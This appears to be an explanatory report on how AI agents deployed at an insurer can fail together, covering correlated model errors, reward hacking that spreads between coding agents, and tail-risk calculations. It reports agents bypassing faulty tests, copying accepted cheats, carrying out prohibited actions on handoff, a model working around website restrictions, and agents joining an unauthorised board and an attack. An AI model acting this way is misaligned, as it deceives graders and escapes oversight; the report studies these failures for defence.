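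Researchers who test models on multiple-choice questions often use *agreement when both are wrong*, which is how often two models pick the same wrong option when both answer incorrectly. This matters when one agent checks another's work. If the payment agent and its checker both miscalculate a claim, the mismatch raises an alarm when their amounts differ, but the firm pays the wrong amount when they agree.

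The *beta factor* is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with other components. It comes from safety engineering, where nuclear, railway and oil companies use it for equipment such as valves and detectors. The payment agent's beta factor is 0.5, because the example assumed that half its bad months came from the shared model. For two components that rarely fail, the beta factor almost equals the correlation between their failures, because nearly all their joint failures come from the common cause.

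Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in an industry handbook. The installations varied widely, and some had no common cause failures in certain kinds of equipment, so even a good average can be wrong for a single site. These values are probably too low for agents on one model, because copies of a model tend to fail on the same inputs, while valves of the same design wear out at different rates.

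None of the three measures gives the number of agents that fail at once. Suppose half of each agent's failures come from a fault that hits all 30 agents on Model A. Once one agent has failed, the chance that a given other agent has failed too is about one half. Suppose instead that every fault hits 16 of the 30 agents at random. The chance is again about one half (15 ÷ 29), but no fault hits more than 16 agents. A firm that knows only the correlation between pairs cannot tell these situations apart.

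### Different models, same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%. Random choice would give 13% there because most questions had ten options.

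Random choice is a low baseline, though, because people who write exam questions choose wrong options that look right. Two strangers who didn't know the answer would also agree more than a third of the time, so some of the 60% agreement comes from the questions.

The agreement between a Google model and one from the company Writer is harder to explain that way. The two chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. The insurer could run the same comparison on a tool whose vendor won't name the underlying model, provided customers can ask the tool questions.

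Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A payment checker that runs on the same model as the payment agent has this weakness.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) also measured correlations in arithmetic. It gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models. These figures help estimate how much the insurer would gain by moving its payment agents to Model B. After the move, the effective number of models would be 1.91 if the errors of Models A and B were unrelated and 1.04 if they were identical. Models A and B would carry 34.6% and 63.5% of the exposure, so a correlation of r between them would add 2 × 0.346 × 0.635 × r to the Herfindahl index of 0.523. The effective number would therefore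 be 1.45 if r were 0.38 and 1.24 if r were 0.65.

Spiro (2026) reports a higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, which stayed about the same without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half the events happen, and two people who know nothing about them guess probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both guess too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's guesses have a variance of 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore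 weak evidence that the models make forecasts in similar ways. Stronger evidence is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Provider and capability

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied decisions instead of answers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five responses per scenario, removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, and correlated the rest between pairs of models. More capable pairs had higher correlations. Having the same provider made no significant difference.

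Kim and colleagues did find that models from the same company share more errors, but the effect was small, at 6.6 percentage points of agreement on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Ross and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect of that size, because their seven models form only 21 pairs, compared with over 60,000 on Hugging Face and nearly 2,500 on Helm. When Kim and colleagues had 20 models (190 pairs) rate job applicants' résumés, they found no significant company effect either. The outcomes also differ, since Kim and colleagues measured shared errors, while the trading that remains after Ross and colleagues remove the price gap may include sensible reactions to the analysts as well as mistakes.

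Both studies link higher capability to more agreement on errors. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on errors, over twice the effect of two models coming from the same company. Having different providers is therefore poor evidence that models fail independently, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate diversity.

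### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. They can make a critical program more reliable by having several teams write it separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

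Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

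Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In the most common fault, many programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

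Changing the coding tool helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had some failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that drop comes from one bad program, which accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program mean would be about 173. Since 68% of the groups never failed, the others must have averaged about 416 failures each, and the maximum was 419. So most groups either never failed or failed on nearly all the inputs where their members' failures overlapped. Voting removed mistakes that only one member made, but not those that two members made on the same input.

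### One model in many roles

These studies mostly compare different models, but the insurer is mainly worried about 30 agents running on the same model. There is little direct evidence on that case.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on whether varying the prompt makes failures more independent. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, using a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Programs written under different prompts failed the same tests almost as often as programs written under the same prompt. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. A vote among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, compared with 44% when the programs came from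 at least two models.

Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlap more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Their overlap score rose from 2.0 on ordinary tests to 3.4 on edge cases. Much of that rise is because the score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. But the number of tests explains only part of the increase in the gap between same-model and mixed-model pairs, from 0.36 to 0.78, so programs from one model do seem to be most alike on the hardest inputs.

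In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) gave copies of one model the roles of different medical specialists and had them diagnose the same patients. On a Qwen model, the error correlation was 0.69 between two copies with the same role and 0.65 between two with different roles. On a Gemma model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64. The ranges of uncertainty overlap on both models, and the same-role figure for Qwen rests on only seven pairs, so the roles may have made no difference. But the specialists were all doing the same task. A claims agent and a coding agent do far more different work than two doctors diagnosing one patient, so their errors could be much less correlated.

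For tools, there seems to be no study that gives agents on one model different tools and compares their failures.

Ross and colleagues filled simulated markets with copies of a single model. When the copies read neutral commentary, every trade pushed the price towards the true value. When they all read the same false commentary, which claimed that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high, only 42% to 68% of trades did so, depending on the model. A wrong entry in the insurer's claims database could similarly affect all the agents that read it.

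Adding more copies helps very little against errors like these. If the errors of N agents have the same variance and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

variance of one agent × (r + (1 − r) ÷ N).

Only the second term shrinks as N grows, so the first limits how much averaging can reduce the variance. With r = 0.65, an average over 30 copies still has 66% of the variance of a single agent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar limit for agents that extract information from a source, and observes it in one model's repeated answers.

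### Why benchmark errors may not predict harmful actions

The insurer can't take 0.65 from a medical study and use it for its own agents, because even for the same agents, the correlation depends heavily on the questions used to measure it. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found much stronger correlations between agents on two sets of factual questions than on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

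Benchmarks also measure whether a model knows or can work out an answer, but harm often has another source. When Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, the problem was its persistence, which a model can have whatever its benchmark scores. Such actions are also rare. Models make many mistakes on most benchmarks, since a test that every model passes can't rank them, but a correlation among common mistakes may not hold for an action that an agent takes once in 10,000 tasks.

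Benchmarks measure errors rather than the actions that follow, so their figures could be too high or too low for the insurer's purpose, and published work doesn't show which. If an over-agreeable model leads two agents to make different mistakes, a researcher comparing their outputs would see no agreement, even though both failures have the same cause. Two agents could also make the same mistake with different consequences, if a manager has to approve one agent's work while the other can send money.

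### A test the insurer can run

A firm can get a closer measure by testing its own agents on the work they do. The insurer might start with 200 situations that would cause harm if an agent handled them badly, such as a forged repair bill, a policy that lapsed the day before the accident, or an instruction hidden in an attachment. It then writes a version of each situation for every agent. The payment agent receives the forged bill as an approved claim, and the customer service agent receives it as an attachment to a complaint. If a situation makes no sense for an agent, the insurer leaves it out for that agent and compares each pair of agents only on the situations both were tested on.

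The agents should run in a copy of the firm's systems where no real money moves, and the score should depend on the actions they take. People or fixed rules should do the scoring, because a model that makes the same mistakes as the agents would mark those mistakes as correct.

One run per case is not enough. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 agent runs, and all four models tested sometimes took different steps on identical inputs. An agent that fails 10% of its runs may be failing at random on any case, or failing every time on a tenth of the cases. Random failures in two agents rarely coincide, but systematic ones can coincide every time. If the insurer runs each case five times and counts a failure only when the agent fails at least three runs, an agent with purely random failures would fail under 1% of cases. (Consistency is no proof of being right. On hard tasks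 the study marked 52 of 61 consistent results as wrong, though about 30% of those were correct answers in different words.)

The insurer can then count joint failures for each pair. The table shows invented results for the payment agent and its checker.

| | Checker succeeds | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent succeeds | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Payment agent fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
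| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

If the failures were independent, the two agents would fail together on an average of 20 × 30 ÷ 200 = 3 cases. They failed together on 12. Under the test that Nogueira and colleagues use, the standard deviation of this count is about 1.5, so 12 is roughly six standard deviations above the average. Because the agents have different failure rates, p₁ and p₂, the denominator of the correlation formula is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂). The resulting correlation is 0.42.

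A firm also needs to test a checker on the work it actually receives. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing how often the checker misses errors made by the agent it checks with how often it misses errors from an unrelated source. If it misses 40% of a payment agent's wrong payments but only 10% of those planted by staff, the ratio is 4, and a ratio of 1 would mean independence. Ghanem reports no experiment of this kind, but sensibly advises calculating the ratio separately for each type of fault, since a checker may catch wrong amounts and miss forged bills, and repeating the test whenever either model changes.

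For the 30 agents on Model A, the insurer should also count how many fail on each case. Five cases on which 25 agents each fail are a bigger concern than 125 cases on which only one agent fails, although the total number of failures is the same. The insurer should review the cases on which every agent agrees, too. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or novel case as a possible warning, because agents that make the same error appear to confirm one another.

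### How uncertain the result is

To get a range for the correlation, the insurer can resample its 200 cases several thousand times, each time drawing 200 at random with repeats allowed and recalculating the correlation. For the table above, the middle 95% of results would run from about 0.24 to 0.60, which is wide even with 200 cases and a thousand runs per agent.

Rare joint failures are even harder to measure. If two agents never fail together in 200 cases, their true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 1.5%. In the opening example, independent agents would fail together once in 10,000 cases. To show that the true rate is no higher than that, the insurer would need about 30,000 cases without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise conclude that when failures must be extremely rare,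 experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions of software fail independently.

The test also covers only failures caused by the cases themselves. A bad update or a serving error affects many agents in the same week, whatever they are working on, and a test run the week before would miss it. The insurer can rerun its cases after each update to Model A and record how many of the 30 agents got worse. Over time, these records show how widely model updates affect the agents.

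For faults like these, the insurer can also estimate a beta factor from its incident log by reviewing each failure with the staff involved and deciding whether it had a shared cause, much as Hauge and colleagues did. If the log holds 60 agent failures and 12 of them had shared causes, the beta factor is 20%. But those 12 failures may have come from only three events, and one more event that hit ten agents would raise the figure to 22 out of 70, or 31%. With so few events, the insurer would do better to calculate its losses twice, using the 20% from its log and then the 50% it assumed at the start.

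## Faults that pass from one agent to another

The insurer tested its agents one at a time, so its correlations leave out *spread*, which is when a fault passes from one agent to another through messages, shared files or tools. Reid and colleagues call this "cascading failures" and list it separately from monoculture collapse.

An update that makes Model A too trusting is a common fault because it reaches all 30 of the model's agents, even if they never exchange a message. A fault spreads when one agent picks it up from another, which can happen without any change to the model. For example, a coding agent that can't get its program past a test might write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. It then saves the program in a shared library, where another coding agent finds the trick and reuses it.

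The insurer needs one number for common faults and another for spread, because a trick in a shared file can also reach agents on Model B that read the file. Moving agents to other models may therefore reduce common faults but do little to limit spread. A common fault that appears in ten agents can also spread from each of them.

### What agents copy from each other

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how it spreads, with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. Correct code would fail that test, so an honest agent could either submit code that failed or stop and report the error. The instructions forbade writing code to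 get around the test, but 7% of agents working alone did so.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a file showing each teammate's code from the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents whose file included accepted code that cheated, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work.

In later experiments, Vaid planted the file and changed one thing at a time, which gives better evidence of cause. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. The 44% is probably due to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When no cheat was in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence in their instructions, and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

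Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows agents a method that gets past the test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better when the cheat had no label than when the system had accepted it. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated in the first case and 82% in the second.

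The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

Spread explains only part of the cheating. The initial 11% is about 21 of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted. Only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen a cheat by then, so at least 15 agents began cheating without having seen another agent do it. On another problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so whether agents cheated depended on the task as well as on their neighbours. It seems that a shared tendency to cheat produced many of the first cases and that cheating then spread from them.

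All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave coding agents examples from a small model that had learned to hack its tests. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the main trick in 52% to 85% of its programs, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in under 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it used the trick 15% of the time with three examples and 25% with ten. The difference between the two models is therefore a weak reason to choose a model by its maker, and a firm that tests only first attempts would miss the copying on retries.

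### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

How far a fault spreads also depends on whether any agent stops it, and a team may be worse at this than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and, separately, a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

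The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between the detection target and the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, which averages $1,080 across all 100 patients.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the catch rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A firm can't predict the gap from a model's general ability or from its gap on another task.

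Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Coders kept to their own modules, and teams less often ran the whole program on real data, noticed the missed cases or tried to fix them. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. The explanation fitted the news recommender much less well. The evidence came from a Claude model that read the transcripts knowing how each run had ended. It had to quote supporting passages, but that knowledge could still have biased its judgements.

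Group chats and mutual code review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Only Claude models took part, so results may differ with other models. At the insurer, one agent might read a claim, another estimate the damage and a third pay it, each doing its own step properly, while none compares the payment with the original claim.

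### The branching ratio

The *branching ratio* is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects. Nagaraj and Lee calculate it as

b = c × q,

where c is the average number of agents each agent is connected to and q is the chance that a fault passes along a connection.

If each agent is connected to five others and the chance q that a fault passes to each of them is 10%, the ratio b is 0.5. One affected agent then affects 0.5 others on average, those affect 0.25 more, and so on. The average total, including the first agent, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 agents. For any b below 1, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − b).

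If q is 30%, the ratio is 1.5 and each step is larger than the last, so the outbreak can grow until it runs short of unaffected agents. In a large group, the share S that it finally reaches satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−1.5S).

If a fault affects a share S of the agents, a given agent has on average 1.5S links that would carry the fault to it from affected agents. The chance that it has none is e^(−1.5S), so the chance that the fault reaches it is 1 − e^(−1.5S). This chance must equal S, and the nonzero solution is about 0.58, or 58% of the agents.

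An outbreak above the threshold can still die out early by chance. In this model, the probability that one affected agent sets off a large outbreak happens to equal the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches.

| Branching ratio | What one affected agent leads to in a large group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 affected agents on average |
| 0.9 | 10 affected agents on average |
| 1.2 | A 31% chance of an outbreak that reaches 31% of agents |
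| 1.5 | A 58% chance of an outbreak that reaches 58% |
| 2.0 | An 80% chance of an outbreak that reaches 80% |

The threshold is less sharp in a firm with 40 agents, where ten affected agents would already be a quarter of the total.

The ratio can also change with the difficulty of the task, even when the agents stay the same. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, an agent writes a program after seeing several earlier ones that passed the tests. They calculate the ratio as the number of examples, times the chance that the agent copies a hack when one example contains it, divided by the chance that it writes a passing program when no example contains a hack. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the ratio is about 0.6 on easy tasks that the agent passes 80% of the time. On hard tasks that it passes 20% of the time, the ratio is 2.5, because fewer honest programs displace the hacks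 as examples.

Nagaraj and Lee also separate technical connections, such as shared passwords, from messages that persuade an agent to do something. If the ratio is 0.8 through technical connections and 0.4 through messages, neither route would sustain an outbreak alone, but together they would, because the ratios add up to 1.2. Adding them assumes that an affected agent passes the fault on by both routes. If a persuaded agent can pass on only the message, whether an outbreak is sustained depends on the larger ratio, 0.8, which is below 1.

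### Firms built around a hub

The equation for S assumes a random network, in which any two agents are equally likely to be connected. Many firms instead have a coordinating agent that assigns work to the others.

Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with the insurer's other 39 agents, which have no contact with each other. The 40 agents then have just under two connections each on average. If q is 30%, the ratio is about 0.6, and the formula predicts 2.4 affected agents in total. But a fault that starts in the coordinator reaches about 12 other agents. A fault that starts anywhere else has a 30% chance of reaching the coordinator, which then passes it to about 11 more.

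*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports the same pattern in teams of language-model agents, where errors quickly reached most agents in a hub-shaped team but built up more slowly in a decentralised one.

A firm with many coordinators can count separately, for each pair of groups, how many agents in one group an affected agent in the other affects, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes. If an affected coordinator affects four specialists on average, and each of those affects 0.3 coordinators, one affected coordinator leads to 1.2 others after two steps. The outbreak can therefore grow even though each affected specialist affects fewer than one coordinator on average.

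### Measuring the ratio

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) splits the ratio into two parts that a firm can measure: the number of handoffs an affected agent makes to other agents before the fault is corrected or contained, and the chance that a recipient adopts the fault. A fault that lasts three days gets about three times as many handoffs as one that lasts a day, so diffusion of responsibility can raise the ratio by delaying correction.

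The insurer can count handoffs in its message and file logs. To measure adoption, it can plant harmless errors, such as an out-of-date repair code, in test copies of its shared files. Suppose it plants 50 errors and finds 60 cases of an agent copying one directly from a planted file. The ratio is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, with a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 1.5, so the insurer can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 1. If the ratio stayed at 1.2, the insurer would need about 115 planted errors to rule out 1, and more if a few of the errors accounted for most of the copies.

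Errors that staff make up may also be too easy for agents to ignore. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that other agents had written but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. Real mistakes from the insurer's incident log would make a better test.

The form in which a fault is passed on also matters. Wu and colleagues had agents take over tasks in which a previous agent had been about to do something prohibited. Depending on the model, the new agent carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The insurer should therefore plant some errors in half-finished work. Even then, the test would cover only the first handoff. In some of Hu and colleagues' chains of agents, the copied code gained more persuasive comments justifying the hack as it passed from agent to agent, and the hack spread more.

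Logs can also miss connections that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate environments using the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents. They put three random markers in one environment and read all three from the other. They had supplied the network address, which an agent would have had to find for itself.

### Common risk without a common model

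Agents on different models can still develop a common risk if they defer to each other. Nagaraj and Lee model each agent's loss as its own loss plus a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss. The average loss per agent then works out as

average own loss ÷ (1 − λ).

Suppose each agent's own errors cost $1,500 a month on average. If λ is 0.1, the average monthly loss is $1,667 per agent, or about $67,000 for all 40. If λ is 0.6, the loss rises to $3,750 per agent, or $150,000 for all 40.

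A constant λ raises monthly costs but does not create a common risk, because separate errors still largely average out across many agents. A common risk appears when λ rises for all the agents at once. After a storm, for example, claims pile up with little evidence, and each agent may rely more on what the others have concluded. Losses then rise together even if all 40 agents run on different models.

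Nagaraj and Lee describe the rise in λ under stress as a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which language models played a trading game and followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. That suggests λ is normally low. But models instructed to maximise profit were more likely to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so a firm's instructions can change λ.

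### Telling spread from a common fault

If 12 agents fail in one month, the cause could be a shared fault, spread from one agent to another, or deference. Nagaraj and Lee point out that totals alone can't distinguish these causes. Timing helps when a fault appears in every agent at the moment of an update, which suggests a shared fault. But a shared disposition that only some tasks bring out will surface in one agent after another, much like a fault that spreads.

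Wu and colleagues describe a real case with this problem. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 participants had used an unauthorised message board for OpenAI agents, and that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The board shows that agents exchanged information, but not how they first found it. They could have found it through a hidden channel, through shared starting material or independently.

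The insurer can get a clearer answer by picking half of its coding agents at random each week and hiding other agents' recent programs from them. A fault in Model A would affect both halves, while spread through the programs would mainly affect the half that can still read them. If forbidden shortcuts appear in 8% of the programs written by agents that can read others' work and 5% of those written by agents that can't, spread accounts for roughly three percentage points.

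The agents should start each week with new conversations. Vaid found that after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The insurer would also have to wait for about 1,000 programs from each half to reliably detect a gap between 8% and 5%.

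## Calculating the loss across all agents

To calculate its total loss as a single figure, the insurer still needs a failure rate. Suppose each of the 30 agents on Model A has a 2% chance each month of a *faulty day*, on which it malfunctions and loses its full exposure before someone stops it, and that no agent has more than one faulty day a month. The 30 exposures add up to $4.8 million, including $3 million from the six payment agents.

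The average monthly loss is 2% of $4.8 million, or $96,000, whether the agents fail separately or together. The worst months depend heavily on which of the two it is. (The calculation leaves out spread, which would turn some separate faults into joint ones.)

### When the agents fail separately

If failures are independent, the chance that exactly k of the 30 agents have a faulty day in the same month is

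C(30, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98³⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from 30. No agent fails in 55% of months, one fails in 33%, and two fail in 10%. The chance that ten or more fail is about 2 in 10 billion, which would be one such month in roughly 400 million years.

Nobody could have evidence for a rate that low. It rests entirely on the assumption of independence.

### The same agents with a common fault

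Now suppose half of each agent's risk comes from the model. In 1% of months, a common fault in Model A gives all 30 agents a faulty day. For each agent's total to stay at 2%, its chance q of a separate fault must satisfy

1 − 0.99 × (1 − q) = 0.02,

so q is 1.01%. (It is slightly above 1% because both kinds of fault sometimes fall in the same month.) All 30 agents now fail together in one month out of 100, or about once in eight years.

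Two agents both fail if the common fault strikes, or if it doesn't and each has a separate fault. The chance of this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0101² = 0.0101. The correlation between their failures, ρ, is therefore

(0.0101 − 0.02²) ÷ (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.49.

The correlation gives an *effective number* of agents, meaning the number of independent agents that would make the total loss vary as much as it does now. If n equal agents each have a loss with variance v, the earlier formula for an average error gives their total a variance of

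n × v × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If m independent agents shared the same work, each would have n ÷ m times the exposure, and the variance of their total would be n² × v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For 30 agents and a correlation of 0.49, m is about 2.

With the common fault, 73% of the insurer's months have no faulty day, compared with 55% when failures are independent, because the same number of failures is packed into fewer months. A manager who judged the agents by their typical month would therefore prefer the arrangement with the common fault, even though it is more dangerous.

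In *The Flattening*, a student essay for a risk prize, Hatmi (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simulated firm of 200 employees who rely on AI for decisions. Average errors fall by 38%, but the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%. The result depends on assuming that 8% of quarters are crises, during which the AI becomes less reliable. Hatmi took that rate from failures of large IT projects and describes the exercise as a stress test, not a forecast.

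### Averaging the worst months

The average loss is the same in both cases, so the insurer needs a measure of its bad months. It could use a *percentile loss*, which banks call value-at-risk, or *expected shortfall*. The 99th percentile loss is the amount that the monthly loss doesn't exceed in 99% of months. Expected shortfall at 99% is the average loss in the worst 1% of months.

If the agents fail independently, the percentile loss is $650,000 and the expected shortfall is about $0.9 million. In most of the worst 1% of months, either two payment agents fail, or one fails along with a few agents whose failures cost less. With the common fault, the worst 1% of months are the ones in which all 30 agents fail, so the expected shortfall is $4.8 million.

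If the insurer had relied on the effective number here, it would have underestimated its expected shortfall by about half. Two independent agents with exposures of $2.4 million each would have an expected shortfall of about $2.5 million, because both would fail in only one month out of 2,500. The effective number matches the variance of the loss but not the losses in the worst months.

A percentile loss can also mislead, because it ignores how large the losses beyond it are. If the common fault struck in 0.9% of months, the 99th percentile loss would be $1.0 million. If it struck in 1.1% of months, the insurer's risk would hardly change, but the percentile loss would jump to $4.8 million because the fault's frequency had passed 1%. Expected shortfall would rise only from $4.4 million to $4.8 million.

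A group's percentile loss can also exceed the sum of its members' percentile losses. Suppose two independent agents each have a 0.8% chance of losing $1 million in a month. Each agent's 99th-percentile loss is zero, because it loses nothing in 99.2% of months. But at least one of them fails in about 1.6% of months, so their combined 99th-percentile loss is $1 million. A risk register could therefore list a percentile loss of zero for every agent in a firm whose total risk is serious. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because a group's figure is never more than the sum of its members' figures.

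The gap between the two measures can be large. In one of their simulations of customer sessions, Nagaraj and Lee found a 99th percentile loss of about $17,000 and an expected shortfall of about $166,000, because a few sessions ended in large payments that nobody could reverse. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international bank rules, replaced the percentile measure with expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses. Its stated aim was to capture "tail risk", the risk of rare and extreme losses.

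### What drives the answer

Each row of the table uses a different common-fault rate but keeps each agent's total chance of a faulty day at 2%. The average loss is $96,000 in every row.

| Chance of a common fault each month | All 30 agents fail together | Failure correlation | Effective number of agents | Expected shortfall at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Practically never | 0 | 30 | $0.9 million |
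| 0.1% | Once in 83 years | 0.05 | 12 | $1.3 million |
| 0.4% | Once in 21 years | 0.20 | 4.5 | $2.5 million |
| 1% | Once in 8 years | 0.49 | 2.0 | $4.8 million |
| 2% | Once in 4 years | 1 | 1 | $4.8 million |

The 0.4% row corresponds to the beta factor of 20% from the insurer's incident log, and the 1% row to the 50% assumed at the start. Up to a rate of 1%, each extra tenth of a percentage point adds about $0.4 million to the expected shortfall. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be very hard to detect in a test, raises the expected shortfall by almost half.

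The last two rows have the same expected shortfall, although common faults happen twice as often in the last row. Expected shortfall here is the average loss over the worst 1% of months, so once common faults fill those months, more of them can't raise it. The insurer should therefore report the assumed rate of common faults next to the expected shortfall.

Suppose the insurer starts from the 1% row and can halve either the separate faults or the common ones. Either choice would save about $24,000 a month on average, so a firm that ranked its projects by average savings would rank them equally. But halving the separate faults would leave the expected shortfall at $4.8 million, while halving the common faults would cut it to $2.8 million.

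The loss from each faulty day may also be higher when every agent fails at once. Banks face the same problem with loans, because collateral sells for less in a recession. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that banks using their own estimates must therefore base them on the share of a loan they would lose in a downturn. If 30 agents malfunctioned on the same day and staff recovered none of the misdirected payments, instead of the half that the insurer assumed, the total loss would be $7.8 million.

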